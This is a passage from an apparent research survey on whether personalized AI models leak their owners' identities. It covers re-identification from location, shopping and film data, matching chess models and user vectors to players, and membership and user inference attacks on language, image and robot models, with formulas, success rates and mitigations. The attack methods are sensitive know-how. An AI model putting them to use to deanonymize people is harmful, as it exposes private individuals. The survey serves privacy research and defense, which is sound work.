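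In location data from 500,000 people, the attack's first guess was right for 79% of targets, and the right person was in the top ten for 93%. In online grocery orders from 85,000 people, which include no locations, the first guess was right for 65%, even though the average customer ordered only about once every two weeks. The attacker can also tell which guesses to act on, because matches given more than a 95% chance of being right were wrong about 5% of the time in the location data and 4% in the grocery data.

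People's habits change slowly. Each extra week between the dataset and the attacker's information reduced the attack's accuracy by slightly less than one percentage point, over gaps of up to nine weeks. Moving every recorded location by an average of two kilometers still left 59% of first guesses correct. The people the attack identified most reliably tended to visit more places and live in less crowded areas.

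The main limitation is that the two sets of records being matched came from the same phone network or the same shop. An attacker with someone's social media posts would have to match one kind of behavior to another. Tournier and de Montjoye expect this to work as well but, for ethical and legal reasons, did not try it. In the browsing study, Oliveira and colleagues split ten hours of each person's browsing in half and linked the two halves for 80% of people by their ten most-visited domains. The halves were adjacent in time, which makes them easy to link, and the study does not show how long such a fingerprint lasts.

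A profile of this kind is already a small model of a person. A histogram of where somebody has been also predicts where that person will go next, and the shared weights play roughly the same role as the shared features in a personalized reward model. But some models of behavior reveal more than others. Tournier and de Montjoye contrast their profiles with recommender systems, which learn that people who bought one thing tend to like another, whereas their attack uses what is peculiar to one shopper. A personalized preference model does some of both. Its personal part resembles a profile, and it can be informative only if people differ in stable ways. They do in where they go, what they buy and how they play chess, where researchers have recognized players by their moves.

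### Why small tests flatter an attack

Many identification studies test a method on a few hundred people and report a high score. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) examines what such a score implies for a larger crowd. It starts from a simple case in which people who look the same to the attacker form a group, and the attacker guesses at random within it. If seven people out of ten are unique and the other three look alike, the attacker identifies the seven and, on average, one of the three, for a score of 80%. In general, the score is the number of groups divided by the number of people, with each unique person counted as a group of one.

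As the crowd grows, each newcomer either forms a new group or joins an existing one, and a method's accuracy depends on how often each happens. Rocher and colleagues describe this with entropy, which measures how varied people are overall, and tail complexity, which measures how much of that variety lies in rare types. Given a method's accuracy at two or more small crowd sizes, one can fit both numbers and predict its accuracy in larger crowds. In their example, a method that correctly identifies 99% of people among 100 and 80% among 1,000 will identify only about 21% among 10,000.

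A simpler case than theirs gives nearly the same figures and shows why accuracy drops so steeply. Suppose there are about 2,150 types of people, all equally common. Among 100 people, hardly any two share a type, and the attacker is right 98% of the time. Among 1,000, more people share a type, and accuracy is 80%. Among 10,000, nearly every type has already appeared, so newcomers only make the groups larger, and accuracy falls to 21%. If there are many rare types instead, newcomers keep adding new ones and accuracy falls slowly. One face recognition system's accuracy fell so little as more people were added that the law predicts 62% accuracy when a single photograph is compared with the whole world's population.

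Rocher and colleagues tested the law on 476 published or measured curves. When they predicted the score for a crowd ten times larger than the one tested, they were typically off by about 5 percentage points for exact matching and about 10 for machine-learning methods. The 10-point error is the relevant one for preference models, so a forecast for them should count as a rough guide.

They note that identification by location has worked in large populations, while identification by writing style or by the apps on a phone has not. They examined a writing-style system that its developers had tested on 500 authors, and its accuracy falls quickly above 100 to 1,000 people.

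That remark needs an update for text, though perhaps not for writing style. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* studied people whose accounts on the technology forum Hacker News linked to their LinkedIn profiles. It removed the links and other direct identifiers, then had language models match each profile to its account. When tuned so that 90% of its guesses were correct, the attack identified 68% of the people among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. The models relied on facts that people had mentioned, such as jobs, places and interests, which evidently remain useful in much larger groups than writing style does.

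A preference model can contain information about both a person's stylistic preferences and facts about them. Preferring short answers is a matter of style that many people share, while regularly asking about one small town's tram line is closer to a fact about the person.

### From places to tastes

The Netflix ratings are the best evidence that people's tastes can single them out, as the places they visit can. Narayanan and Shmatikov scored each anonymous record by how well it matched the few ratings the attacker knew, giving more weight to rarely rated films. A film rated by 100 subscribers counted 2.5 times as much as one rated by 100,000. They accepted the best-scoring record as a match only if it beat the second-best by more than 1.5 standard deviations of the scores. They needed this threshold because Netflix had published only about an eighth of its subscribers' records, so the target's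 might not be among them. When they deleted a target's record and ran the attack again, it usually reported correctly that the record was missing.

The attack could single out 99% of the records using eight known ratings with dates accurate to within two weeks, even if two of the ratings were completely wrong. For 68% of the records, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough.

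Each bit of information halves the number of candidates, so picking one of 480,189 subscribers takes about 19 bits. An attacker who knew two dated ratings needed only about 3 more bits, so each dated rating had supplied roughly 8. Most of that information probably comes from which film the person watched and when, rather than from whether they liked it.

Tastes identify people less well when there are no accurate dates and the opinions come from different places. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* also tested this, on 9,781 people who discussed films both in Reddit's main film forum and in smaller ones. Language models turned each person's comments into two sets of film reviews and tried to match them. At the same 90% accuracy, the attack found 3% of the people who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Overall it found 8.5%,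 because most people had mentioned very few films in both places.

Preference comparisons are poorer still, since all that the person adds may be a single choice, which can carry one bit at most.

The following figures are an illustration and do not come from any study. Naming one person out of 1.5 million, the size of the crowd in the 2013 phone study, takes log₂(1,500,000) ≈ 20.5 bits. An attacker would therefore need at least 21 choices, even if every comparison split the remaining candidates exactly in half and nobody ever clicked carelessly. Real choices are noisy. If a random quarter of them come out reversed, information theory puts the most that one choice can convey at

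1 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25 + 0.75 log₂ 0.75 ≈ 0.19 bits,

and the minimum rises to 20.5 / 0.189, or about 109 choices. With a tenth reversed it would be 39. The median of 67 comparisons per person in Community Alignment falls between the two.

These are minimums, and ordinary comparisons are far from ideal. Suppose 80% of people truly prefer the same response, which is common when one answer is better, and a quarter of clicks are the reverse of the person's true preference. Each choice then conveys only about 0.12 bits, so singling out one person takes at least about 168 comparisons. The comparisons must also measure different preferences. A model that describes people only by how much they like brevity and formality, with ten levels of each, can distinguish 100 types of user. With 1.5 million people, each type contains 15,000 on average, and a thousand more comparisons about brevity would not separate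 the people within a type.

Rocher and colleagues warn against using bit counts as forecasts. The popular rule that 33 bits are enough to identify anybody on Earth assumes that all combinations of traits are equally common. They calculate that, with 40 bits of entropy, an attacker could correctly identify 99% of the world's population or only 45%, depending on the tail of the distribution. An average also hides the people at the extremes. Somebody with very unusual tastes may stand out after a few choices, as a Netflix subscriber did after rating two obscure films, but somebody who always sides with the majority may never stand out.

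The number of candidates matters at least as much as the number of choices. The former colleague who suspects that the data came from one of five acquaintances needs only 2.3 bits to identify the person. That takes three perfect choices, or at least 13 if a quarter are reversed. But few people know their friends' taste in chatbot answers well enough to predict those choices.

A trained model cannot get around these limits, because it cannot contain more information about a person than its training data did. If a stolen user vector came from 20 clicks on prompts that the company chose, an attacker can recover at most 20 bits about the person from it, even by testing it on thousands of comparisons. This protection disappears when people write their own prompts, as they did in PRISM, because one sentence about a job or an illness can rule out more people than a hundred clicks.

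## Can a model trained on one person be matched to that person?

Researchers have studied this question most thoroughly in chess, where public databases hold thousands of games by the same person and every move is a choice among many legal ones. The models in these studies learn to imitate a player from recorded games, whereas a personalized assistant is trained to please its user. The chess models also usually have far more data about each person than a preference model does. The results therefore show how recognizable a personal model can be under good conditions.

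### Four hundred chess players

*Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022) started with Maia, a model that predicts the moves of typical players at a given level. The researchers chose 400 amateurs who had each played at least 20,000 games on the website Lichess. For each player, they made a full copy of Maia and trained it further on 80% of that player's games.

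Personalizing Maia improved its predictions by only 4 to 5 percentage points. With the first few moves excluded, the version of Maia closest to a player's level predicted about 52% of the player's moves, and the personal copy predicted 56% to 58%. The researchers had expected that individual styles would not differ enough for personalizing to help much.

Yet the copies identified people almost perfectly. The researchers took 100 games by one player, ran all 400 models on them, and named the player whose model predicted the most moves. They were right 98% of the time, compared with 0.25% for guessing, although nobody had trained the models to identify anyone. Accuracy fell when they used fewer games or ignored the early moves:

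| Games available | All moves | Without each side's first 5 moves | Without each side's first 15 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 47% | 11% |
| 30 | 94% | 81% | 26% |
| 100 | 98% | 95% | 55% |

Openings help so much because players learn them by heart and repeat them. By the fifteenth move almost every position is new to the model, so the last column measures how people decide in situations that were not in the training games. Even the 11% is 44 times better than guessing.

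A player's mistakes alone are enough to identify them. When the researchers used only moves that cut a player's chance of winning by more than 10%, which make up about a third of all moves, accuracy rose slightly from 98.3% to 98.9%, a difference of about two players. A classifier given only how bad each move was never got above 1.4% accuracy. People evidently differ in which mistakes they make, not just in how serious those mistakes are.

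The results were similar on games from December 2020, about a year after the typical training game. But the method needs a lot of data. For players with only about 1,000 games, tuning reduced accuracy from 52.7% to 49.7%, probably because the copies overfitted. With 5,000 games, tuning raised accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points. Later methods need less data because they learn from other players first. The one in *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), for example, starts from known players whom the newcomer resembles.

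### Why a small edge adds up

Suppose the right model predicts 55% of a player's moves and every wrong model predicts 50%. In one game of 40 moves, the right model gets 22 moves right on average and a wrong one gets 20. Luck typically shifts each score by about 3, so a wrong model often scores higher than the right one. Over 100 games, or 4,000 moves, the averages are 2,200 and 2,000, and luck typically shifts each by only about 32. The gap grows in proportion to the number of moves, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number.

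McIlroy-Young and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. The right model will have the highest score, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if the number of moves m satisfies

m > (24/ε²)[ln n + ln(1/δ)].

Here n is the number of models and ε is the relative gain in accuracy, which is 0.1 when accuracy rises from 50% to 55%. (In work on differential privacy the same letter stands for the privacy budget, which is unrelated.)

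The proof sets a threshold halfway between the average score of the right model and that of a wrong one. If the right model scores above the threshold and all the others score below it, the right model has the highest score. For small ε, a standard inequality shows that the chance of any particular model scoring on the wrong side is below e^(−ε²m/24), so the chance that at least one of the n models does is below n·e^(−ε²m/24). Requiring this last quantity to be less than δ and solving for m gives the bound.

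With 400 models, ε = 0.1 and a 90% chance of success, the bound is 2,400 × (ln 400 + ln 10), or just under 20,000 moves. McIlroy-Young and colleagues print ln(100), but the 90% probability they state corresponds to ln(10). Using ln(100) would give about 25,400 moves instead of the 20,000 they report.

At 40 moves a game, 20,000 moves is about 500 games, five times as many as the experiment needed. The bound is cautious because it has to hold in the worst case, but it is also too optimistic in assuming that every wrong model trails the correct one by the same amount. Under that assumption, going from 400 models to 1.5 million only doubles the number of moves needed. But among 1.5 million players, somebody probably plays almost exactly like the target, which is one reason accuracy falls in larger populations.

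The size of the edge matters much more, because halving ε quadruples the number of moves. Suppose a personal preference model predicts its owner's choices 61.2% of the time and other people's models predict them 60% of the time. Then ε is 0.02, and the bound rises to about 500,000 choices. Even if a fifth of that were enough, as in chess, an attacker would need 100,000 choices from the candidate. The median participant in Community Alignment made 67. An attacker is therefore very unlikely to match a weakly personalized model to its owner by counting correct predictions, but might still recognize the owner from a job or a town mentioned in the model's answers.

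### From a nameless model to a name

The 400-player experiment starts with some games and searches over models. Someone who finds a nameless model has to start with the model and search over people. This is harder to do properly because some people are easier to predict than others.

Suppose an unlabeled model was tuned on Carla's games. It predicts 55% of her moves but 58% of Dan's, because Dan nearly always plays the obvious move. An attacker who looks only at these scores would accuse Dan. But the untuned model predicts 51% of Carla's moves and 59% of Dan's. Tuning raised Carla's score by 4 percentage points and lowered Dan's by 1, which suggests that the model was tuned on Carla's games. The untuned model is a comparison model, meaning a similar model that did not train on the candidate's data. The original experiment did not need one because all 400 models predicted the same games, so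 a player whose moves were easy to predict raised every model's score.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that players whose moves Maia predicted well were also easier for their personal models to predict. They also ran every model on every player's games, which produces all the scores needed for a reverse search, but they report only the search over models. With calibration, the reverse search would probably work well for these 400 players, since each model is clearly more accurate on its own player. This inference assumes that the attacker has about 100 games from every candidate and that the model's owner is one of them. The researchers suggest using a minimum accuracy to reject outsiders, but give no error rates for this.

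A company would be more likely to store user vectors than 400 full copies. In *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025) learned a vector of 256 numbers for each of 47,864 chess players. Each vector controls how strongly a shared model uses each adapter in a shared set. To identify the player behind a set of 100 games, they fitted a new vector to those games, left the rest of the model unchanged, and found the stored vector closest to the new one in direction. That stored vector belonged to the right player 94.4% of the time. Among 2,000 players of Rocket League, a video game in which cars play football, the figure was 86.7%.

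A thief with the vectors and the shared model could do the same with any candidate whose games are public. The thief would fit a vector to each candidate's games and look for the one closest to a stolen vector. Omi and colleagues do not report this search, but it uses the same similarity measure. The preference vectors that Eldagla and colleagues fitted to synthetic users were much less distinctive, and about half matched the wrong person.

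An attacker could also have the nameless model play some games and pass them to a system that recognizes players. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, built such a system by adapting a method for recognizing voices. A neural network turns each game into a vector of 512 numbers, and training moves the vectors of games by the same player closer together and those of games by different players further apart. Averaging the vectors of a person's games gives a vector for that person. The researchers tested the system with 100 known games from each of 2,844 candidates and 100 games from an unknown player. It chose the candidate whose vector was nearest the unknown player's, and was right 86% of the time using only the moves from the fifteenth on.

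This system identified 95% of the 400 players from the first study, again without the openings, while the personal copies of Maia identified 55%. The system's accuracy fell to 54% among 41,184 players, many of them less active. It identified only 31% of a group of top players when there were 2,157 candidates, perhaps because the best players tend to agree on the best move. Players can disguise themselves to some extent. When the researchers split one person's games by the first move, e4 or d4, the two halves were on average as far apart as games by different people.

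This system matches people's games to other games by the same people, so it does not test whether a model's games can be matched to the person it was trained on. Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mixture of Masters*. They trained ten small language models, each on the games of one grandmaster, and had them play against Stockfish, a strong chess program. They then tried to identify the grandmaster with their own recognition system, which works from images of the board. The right grandmaster was among the system's five best guesses 80% of the time for real games and 72% of the time for the models' games. Random guessing among ten candidates would succeed 50% of the time, so the system did not detect very much style even in the real games, but the models kept most of what it could detect.

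Comparing probabilities worked better, ranking the model's own grandmaster as the most likely player for nine of the ten models. On average, each model predicted its own grandmaster's moves only about 1.7 percentage points better than the other nine models did. The model of Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, who had the fewest games (1,208), had no such advantage.

*Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026) is the most direct attempt to match stored vectors to names. Hanna trained a chess model without any games by eight elite players, then learned a vector of 32 numbers for each of them from their games against players outside the group. The model compares this vector with shared features of each possible move and adds the result to the move's score, much as Park and colleagues' reward model weighs the features of a response. Hanna had the eight personal models play each other thousands of times and compared their openings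 with those in 1,609 real games between the eight players that the models had not trained on. Of the 40,320 ways to assign the eight names to the vectors, the correct one matched the real games best.

The result is striking for vectors of only 32 numbers, but the matching requires knowing in advance that the vectors belong to these eight people. It also uses openings, the most recognizable part of the game, and matches all eight vectors together, which is easier than identifying one on its own. The other method Hanna set out to test mainly improved predictions of who would win.

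### Surgeons

Outside games, the evidence is weaker. *Agentic Surgical AI* (2025) describes a model trained to predict surgeons' gestures, such as grasping or positioning a needle. The training data came from JIGSAWS, a public dataset of robotic surgery with only eight surgeons. Zhan and Moore report a membership inference attack with a perfect AUROC of 1.0 and take this as a sign that personalization exposes identity.

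But the attack only had to distinguish vectors used in training from synthetic ones, not one surgeon from another. The vectors it recognized were encodings of short texts such as "Surgeon ID: 3, average skill score: 3.75", so they already contained the surgeon's number and skill. On vectors that the model learned during training, the attack scored 0.469, no better than guessing. The test was also probably tiny. For two of the three kinds of vector, the reported accuracy, precision and recall are what one would get with a single real vector for every eight synthetic ones. The experiment does not measure how recognizable surgeons' styles are, though they may well be recognizable.

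### Working back from behavior to preferences

An attacker might first try to recover the preferences behind a policy, then look for the person who holds them. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates these preferences by finding rewards that would explain the observed behavior. This is difficult mainly because many different rewards explain the same behavior equally well. For example, multiplying every reward by ten does not change the best way to act, and setting every reward to zero makes all policies equally good.

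In *How Private Is Your RL Policy?* (2021), Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning to test privacy. They trained policies to cross 24 small grids in which some squares gave higher rewards than others, adding noise during training to provide differential privacy. Their attacker knew the policy and the rules of the grid, and looked for simple rewards that would make the policy clearly better than its alternatives. Some of the reconstructed reward maps showed the obstacles and the rewarding areas, but one also marked a dead end as rewarding.

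The error was about the same at every privacy budget, including with no privacy protection. Prakash and colleagues conclude that the noise does not protect the rewards, but the reconstruction may have been too rough to detect any protection. For most of the algorithms, the noise setting was about 94,000 times as high at the strictest budget as at the loosest finite one, and a sensitive test should have found some difference. Prakash and colleagues also suggest that a recommender with a separate policy for each user could leak that user's ratings in this way, but they did not test one.

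For a language model trained with DPO, an attacker can skip most of this work, because the policy also serves as a reward model. An attacker who can get the probabilities of two responses under both the tuned model and the original can work out which response the training favored. This may reveal what the customer likes, but the attacker still needs to know a candidate's tastes to match the model to that person.

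An earlier attack on reinforcement-learning policies recovered facts about environments, not people. In *How You Act Tells a Lot*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019) reconstructed the floor plans on which simulated robots had learned to navigate, with an average recovery rate of about 96%. They also inferred which of several robot configurations a policy had trained with. A floor plan can be private, and a household robot's policy might also reveal its user's habits.

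### Models that act like a particular person

Several of the chess researchers have also considered how people might use such models. In *Mimetic Models*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022) define a mimetic model as one trained on a specific person's data to simulate what that person would do in new situations. They call this person the target, and distinguish the target from the model's creator, its operator, and anyone who interacts with it.

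The obvious danger is deception, when somebody mistakes the model for the target. McIlroy-Young and colleagues are more interested in the problems that remain when everyone knows it is a model. A job applicant could practice an interview dozens of times on a model of the interviewer to find out which answers get the best response. An online course could offer students a model of a teaching assistant in place of the real one, which raises questions about consent, pay, and whose reputation suffers if the model is rude. People could also use models of themselves to answer their email, and the recipients might not know how much attention they had received.

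McIlroy-Young and colleagues treat recommender systems as a separate case, because these only predict which content a person will like. A personalized reward model is similar, since it scores responses and does not act. A policy that writes messages in a customer's style is much closer to a mimetic model.

To practice on a model before approaching the person it imitates, someone has to know who that person is, so removing the name from a published model offers some protection. That protection disappears once somebody matches the model to the person. A former colleague who recognized the customer behind the writing assistant could use the model to test different ways of asking for a favor, then send the customer the version that worked best. The customer, who had agreed only to the release of an anonymous copy, might never find out.

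## Can an outsider tell who contributed to a model trained on many people?

One customer's data may slightly change how a shared model trained on it behaves, and an attacker can look for that change even though there is no personal copy of the model to recognize. Researchers have mostly looked for single records, which leave the clearest traces, and less often for the people who supplied them.

### Memorized, or just easy to predict?

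A language model gives each word of a text a probability based on the words before it. Training raises these probabilities for the training texts, so a text that the model predicts unusually well may have been one of them. But the text may just be easy to predict, as Dan's chess moves were, so attackers again need a comparison model. Suppose the target model and a comparison model both give the words of a stock condolence note an average log-probability of −1.5. For an odd complaint about a tram line, the target model's average is −3.0 and the comparison model's is −3.6. The complaint is more likely to be a training text, because the target model's average is 0.6 higher than the comparison model's on the complaint and no higher on the note.

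The strongest attacks train many comparison models, some with the suspected record and some without it. Carlini and colleagues' likelihood ratio attack then tests which group the target model's score for that record fits better. This takes a lot of compute, because a good comparison model can require as much to train as the target.

Such tests have mostly failed on pretraining, in which a language model learns from huge amounts of web text. In 2024, attacks often did little better than guessing. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) attributes this to large training sets and few passes over them, which leave little trace of any one text. Some tests had a reported AUROC of about 0.8, but *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov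 and colleagues, 2025) points out that those tests took their non-members from after the model's cutoff date. An attack could therefore score well by recognizing newer text rather than detecting whether the model had trained on it.

Hayes and colleagues wanted to know whether the attacks had been too weak or there was little to detect. They trained more than 4,000 comparison models of up to a billion parameters, each on a random half of a pool of up to 100 million texts. Each attack used 128 of these models, which few outsiders could afford. For models trained in the usual way, with one pass over the data, AUROC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 and did not steadily rise or fall with model size. Repetition clearly raised it, from 0.620 to 0.744, when they trained a small model twice on half of the texts instead of once on all of them.

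### Why fine-tuning leaks more

Developers fine-tune on far less text than they use for pretraining, and often go over it several times. As with Ana's and Ben's choices, this training adjusts the model most where it gave the right answer a low probability, so it leaves most of its trace at words that are hard for the model to predict. Ilić and colleagues designed an attack based on this.

The attack uses only the words the fine-tuned model would have guessed wrong, and compares their log-probabilities before and after fine-tuning. It then divides the sum of the increases by the sum of the decreases. For example, if the increases add up to 12 and the decreases to 3, the text scores 4. The attacker needs the fine-tuned model's word probabilities and the original model, which is realistic when a company has fine-tuned an open-weight model.

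Ilić and colleagues tested this attack on Llama-2, a model with 7 billion parameters, after fine-tuning it on passages from news articles. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack identified 99.0% of the training passages when fine-tuning changed all the weights, but only 17.6% when it trained an adapter. For the much smaller GPT-2, the figures were 82.6% and 1.5%.

This seems encouraging for systems that store personal taste in adapters, but the protection is unreliable. On shorter news items, the same attack identified 46.7% of the texts used to train a Llama-2 adapter. Ilić and colleagues also tested only one adapter configuration, and larger adapters might memorize more.

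Attacks on image generators need a different measure because these models don't predict words. One method in the survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) degrades a picture, has the model restore it, and compares the result with the original, because models restore their training images more consistently. *GenAI Confessions* (2025) presents a test for single images or whole collections that requires no knowledge of the model's design. The paper also provides pairs of images matched by content, which make it harder for an attack to succeed just by recognizing a subject. Image adapters can leak membership too. According to the survey, one defense for them made an attack little better than guessing but spoiled the pictures, while a later version protected membership and kept image quality high.

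### When training never touches the text

Fine-tuning leaks because it teaches the model to reproduce particular texts. Training that rewards good answers without supplying a text to copy may leak much less. *From Representation to Readout* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on Qwen2-7B, using 64 mathematics problems from the training data and 64 from outside it. The attack used the probability the model gave each problem's written solution.

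| Training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, one pass | 0.66 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, two passes | 0.91 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, same exposure as two passes | 0.49 |

Reinforcement learning made the written solutions less probable, but by the same amount whether or not a problem had been in the training data, because the reward depended only on the final answer. The model's accuracy, however, did differ between the two groups. Before training, it solved 14.1% of the training problems and 13.2% of the others. Afterwards, it solved 17.0% and 8.8%. With so few problems, the true gap could be anywhere from about 1 to 16 percentage points. Still, an attacker who checked answers might find signs of the training data that the probabilities don't show.

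Dai and colleagues conclude that likelihood attacks work best when training directly affects the probabilities the attacks measure. DPO directly affects the probabilities of the responses in its comparisons, and the overview *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) lists such preference data among the material that attacks can detect.

A large and varied training set also seems to make contributors harder to identify. Dai and colleagues examined Tulu 3, an open model whose developers published its fine-tuning data, including real people's chats with ChatGPT from a collection called WildChat. Even with access to the model's internal activations, a simple classifier separated chats used in training from held-out ones with an AUROC of only 0.605. The near-perfect attacks on Llama-2 targeted a model that had trained repeatedly on one narrow collection.

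### Robots that copy demonstrations

Some of the strongest leaks come from models that learn by imitation. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. They fine-tuned each model on about 200 demonstrations of simulated tasks and held back a similar number for comparison.

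The simplest attack gives the model the image and instruction from one moment of a demonstration, then measures how far the model's movement is from the demonstrated one. On OpenVLA, an open robot model, this attack had an average AUROC of 0.92. Averaging the error over a whole demonstration made the attack almost perfect.

Another attack doesn't need the demonstrated movements. The attacker feeds the model the images from a suspected demonstration in order and averages the size of a_t − a_(t−1), the change from each of the model's movements to the next. Smaller changes suggest that the demonstration was in the training data, since the model reproduces familiar demonstrations more smoothly. This attack reached an AUROC above 0.99 on OpenVLA but only 0.55 to 0.66 on π0-fast, so it doesn't work well on every model. Comparing single movements with the demonstrated ones worked on both.

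Peng and colleagues trained both models through adapters, which did not prevent leakage. OpenVLA also leaked early. Its AUROC for single movements was already 0.80 after 1,000 of 25,000 training steps, when the robot still failed 40% of its tasks. The best defense the researchers tried, randomly switching off parts of the network while it runs, reduced the AUROC for single movements to 0.72 and still let the robot complete 67% of its tasks. Adding noise to the movements reduced leakage further but ruined the robot's precision.

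A household robot learning how its owner folds laundry would probably also train repeatedly on a few demonstrations. An attacker would still need images from the suspected demonstration, or very similar ones.

### From records to people

People often contribute many records, so weak evidence about each record can add up. Suppose an attack on single paragraphs has an AUROC of 0.53. If the scores were independent and followed a bell curve, averaging them over about 290 paragraphs from the same source would raise the AUROC to 0.90. Small advantages in prediction added up in the same way over thousands of chess moves.

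*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) reached about 0.9 by pooling over sets of 500 long scientific papers, for a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Those sets contain far more than 290 paragraphs, presumably because scores from related texts are not independent. In *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models*, Proboszcz (2025) found that an artist's pooled works revealed whether they had been in the training data, while single recordings revealed little.

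Pooling still requires the suspected records. The former colleague probably doesn't have the emails that the customer gave the company, but may have others from the same customer. User inference works with these other emails if training on some of a person's texts also makes the model better at predicting that person's other texts.

Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, were the first to test this on large language models. They fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a model with 125 million parameters, on texts from some people and left other people out. They also set aside a tenth of each person's texts for the attacker. Given m such texts, x_1 to x_m, the attack computes

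T = (1/m) Σ log[p(x_i)/p_ref(x_i)],

where p is the probability of a text under the fine-tuned model and p_ref its probability under a comparison model, here GPT-Neo before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning has raised the log-probabilities of three unseen emails by 12, 3 and 6, then T is 7. The attacker accuses anyone whose T is above a chosen threshold.

| Collection | "Users" | Median texts per user | AUROC |
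|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 136 senders | 279 | 88% |
| News articles | 2,839 websites | 87 | 66% |
| Reddit comments | 5,194 accounts | 144 | 56% |

Emails contain names, addresses and signatures, which make a sender's texts resemble each other. Each Enron sender also supplied a much larger share of the training data than each Reddit user did.

The attacker does not need many texts. With one email per sender, the attack reached an AUROC of 73%. For news sites, going from one article to 50 raised the AUROC only from 62% to 68%. More articles make the result depend less on which ones the attacker happens to have, but some sites outside the training data probably resemble those inside it, which makes them hard to tell apart even with many articles.

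Kandpal and colleagues attribute the leak to the model overfitting to contributors as well as to particular texts. As fine-tuning went on, the model kept getting better at predicting new texts by contributors but got worse at predicting everyone else's.

A model ten times larger, with 1.3 billion parameters, had almost the same AUROC on the news articles, 65.3% compared with 65.8% for the smaller model. It predicted everyone's texts better, but the gap between contributors' texts and other people's stayed about the same. Results from two small models are weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

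### Who is easiest to detect

Kandpal and colleagues also derived limits on how large T can be. Let α be the person's share of the training data, D the distribution of that person's texts, and R the distribution of everyone else's. Assume that the fine-tuned model reproduces the mixture αD + (1 − α)R exactly and that the comparison model reproduces R. With enough texts, T then satisfies

log α + KL(D‖R) < T ≤ α χ²(D‖R).

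KL and χ² both measure how unusual the person's texts are. KL is the average of log[D(x)/R(x)] over those texts, and χ² is the average of D(x)/R(x), minus 1.

Both limits follow from the ratio inside the logarithm, αD/R + (1 − α). Dropping 1 − α makes the ratio smaller, so taking logarithms and averaging gives the lower limit. The upper limit uses the inequality log z ≤ z − 1. When z is the ratio, the right side equals α(D/R − 1), whose average is αχ².

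Suppose half of a customer's texts are about trams, compared with 1% of everyone else's, and the texts don't differ in any other way. If the customer supplied 1% of the training data, T is about 0.20, and if they supplied only 0.1%, it is 0.024. If they supplied 1% but wrote about trams only 2% of the time, T is 0.0001, which is too small for an attacker to distinguish from noise. Detection is therefore easiest for people who contribute a lot and write about unusual things.

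A habitual phrase can have the same effect as an unusual topic. Kandpal and colleagues inserted the same short text into everything each real contributor had written. Five tokens, or roughly four words, raised the AUROC for news sites from 63% to 69%. Ten tokens, which is shorter than many email signatures, raised it for Reddit users from 56% to 65%.

Personalized assistants could be especially exposed in this way if customers write their own prompts, because someone might end every request with such a phrase, like "keep it short, no bullet points." But the study concerns text that the model learned to predict, and a preference model trains mainly on choices between responses that another model wrote.

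### What the mitigations did

Kandpal and colleagues tried five ways of reducing the leak.

| Mitigation | Result |
|---|---|
| Limiting the size of each training update | No effect |
| Stopping training early | Little help: 95% of the final AUROC was there after 5% of training on news and 18% on Reddit |
| Removing each site's duplicate articles | AUROC fell from 65.7% to 59.1% |
| Allowing 5 articles per contributor instead of 100 | AUROC fell from 77% to nearly 50%, for news contributors with an inserted phrase |
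| Record-level differential privacy on Enron | AUROC fell from 88.1% to 64.7% at a privacy budget of 2 |

Limiting how much data each person contributes worked best, as the upper limit on T would suggest, but a company can discard most of each person's data only if it has many contributors. Limiting contributions would also conflict with personalization, which needs more data per person.

Differential privacy increased training time from 1.5 hours to 24 and raised the model's prediction error on new emails from 2.43 to 2.77. Even at a loose privacy budget of 32, the error was 2.67, while ordinary training had reached a lower error after a third of one pass over the data. Attack AUROC at that budget was 67.9%, nearly as low as at a budget of 2, so some of the apparent protection may reflect how little the model had learned.

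The guarantee also limits only the effect of a single email, but this attack is meant to identify a person, and a typical Enron sender contributed hundreds of emails. User-level privacy, which *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) tests, limits the combined effect of everything a person contributed.

The experiment was too small to show whether record-level privacy training helped or hurt at strict false positive thresholds. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack identified 4.4% of contributors without privacy training and between 8.8% and 10.3% with it. These percentages match 3, 6 and 7 people out of 68, half of the 136 senders, so the increase amounts to three or four people. With about 68 non-contributors, a single false accusation is already a false positive rate of 1.5%.

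### Later tests on people

*Source-balanced Capped Fisher* (Liu, Zou and Zhu, November 2026) returned to the problem, again with the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo. The method compares each of a candidate's texts with texts by people known not to have contributed. If only 5% of the outsiders' texts score as high, the candidate's text gets an evidence score of −log 0.05, or about 3.0. The method averages these evidence scores over the candidate's texts, capping each at 3.0 so that one extreme result cannot decide the outcome. The cap places someone with two texts in the top 15% above someone with one text in the top 1% and one at the very bottom, reversing the order that uncapped scores would give.

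AUROC was 83% for Enron, 65% for Reddit, 64% for news and 63% for comments by developers of the Chromium web browser. The new method contributed little to the higher figure for Reddit, because a plain average of the scores reached 64%. Liu and colleagues had also made other changes, such as dividing each score by the length of the text.

Their attack on Reddit data did better than chance even though each contributor had supplied only 16 comments to the training data. Limiting how much data each person contributes may therefore not be enough to hide who contributed.

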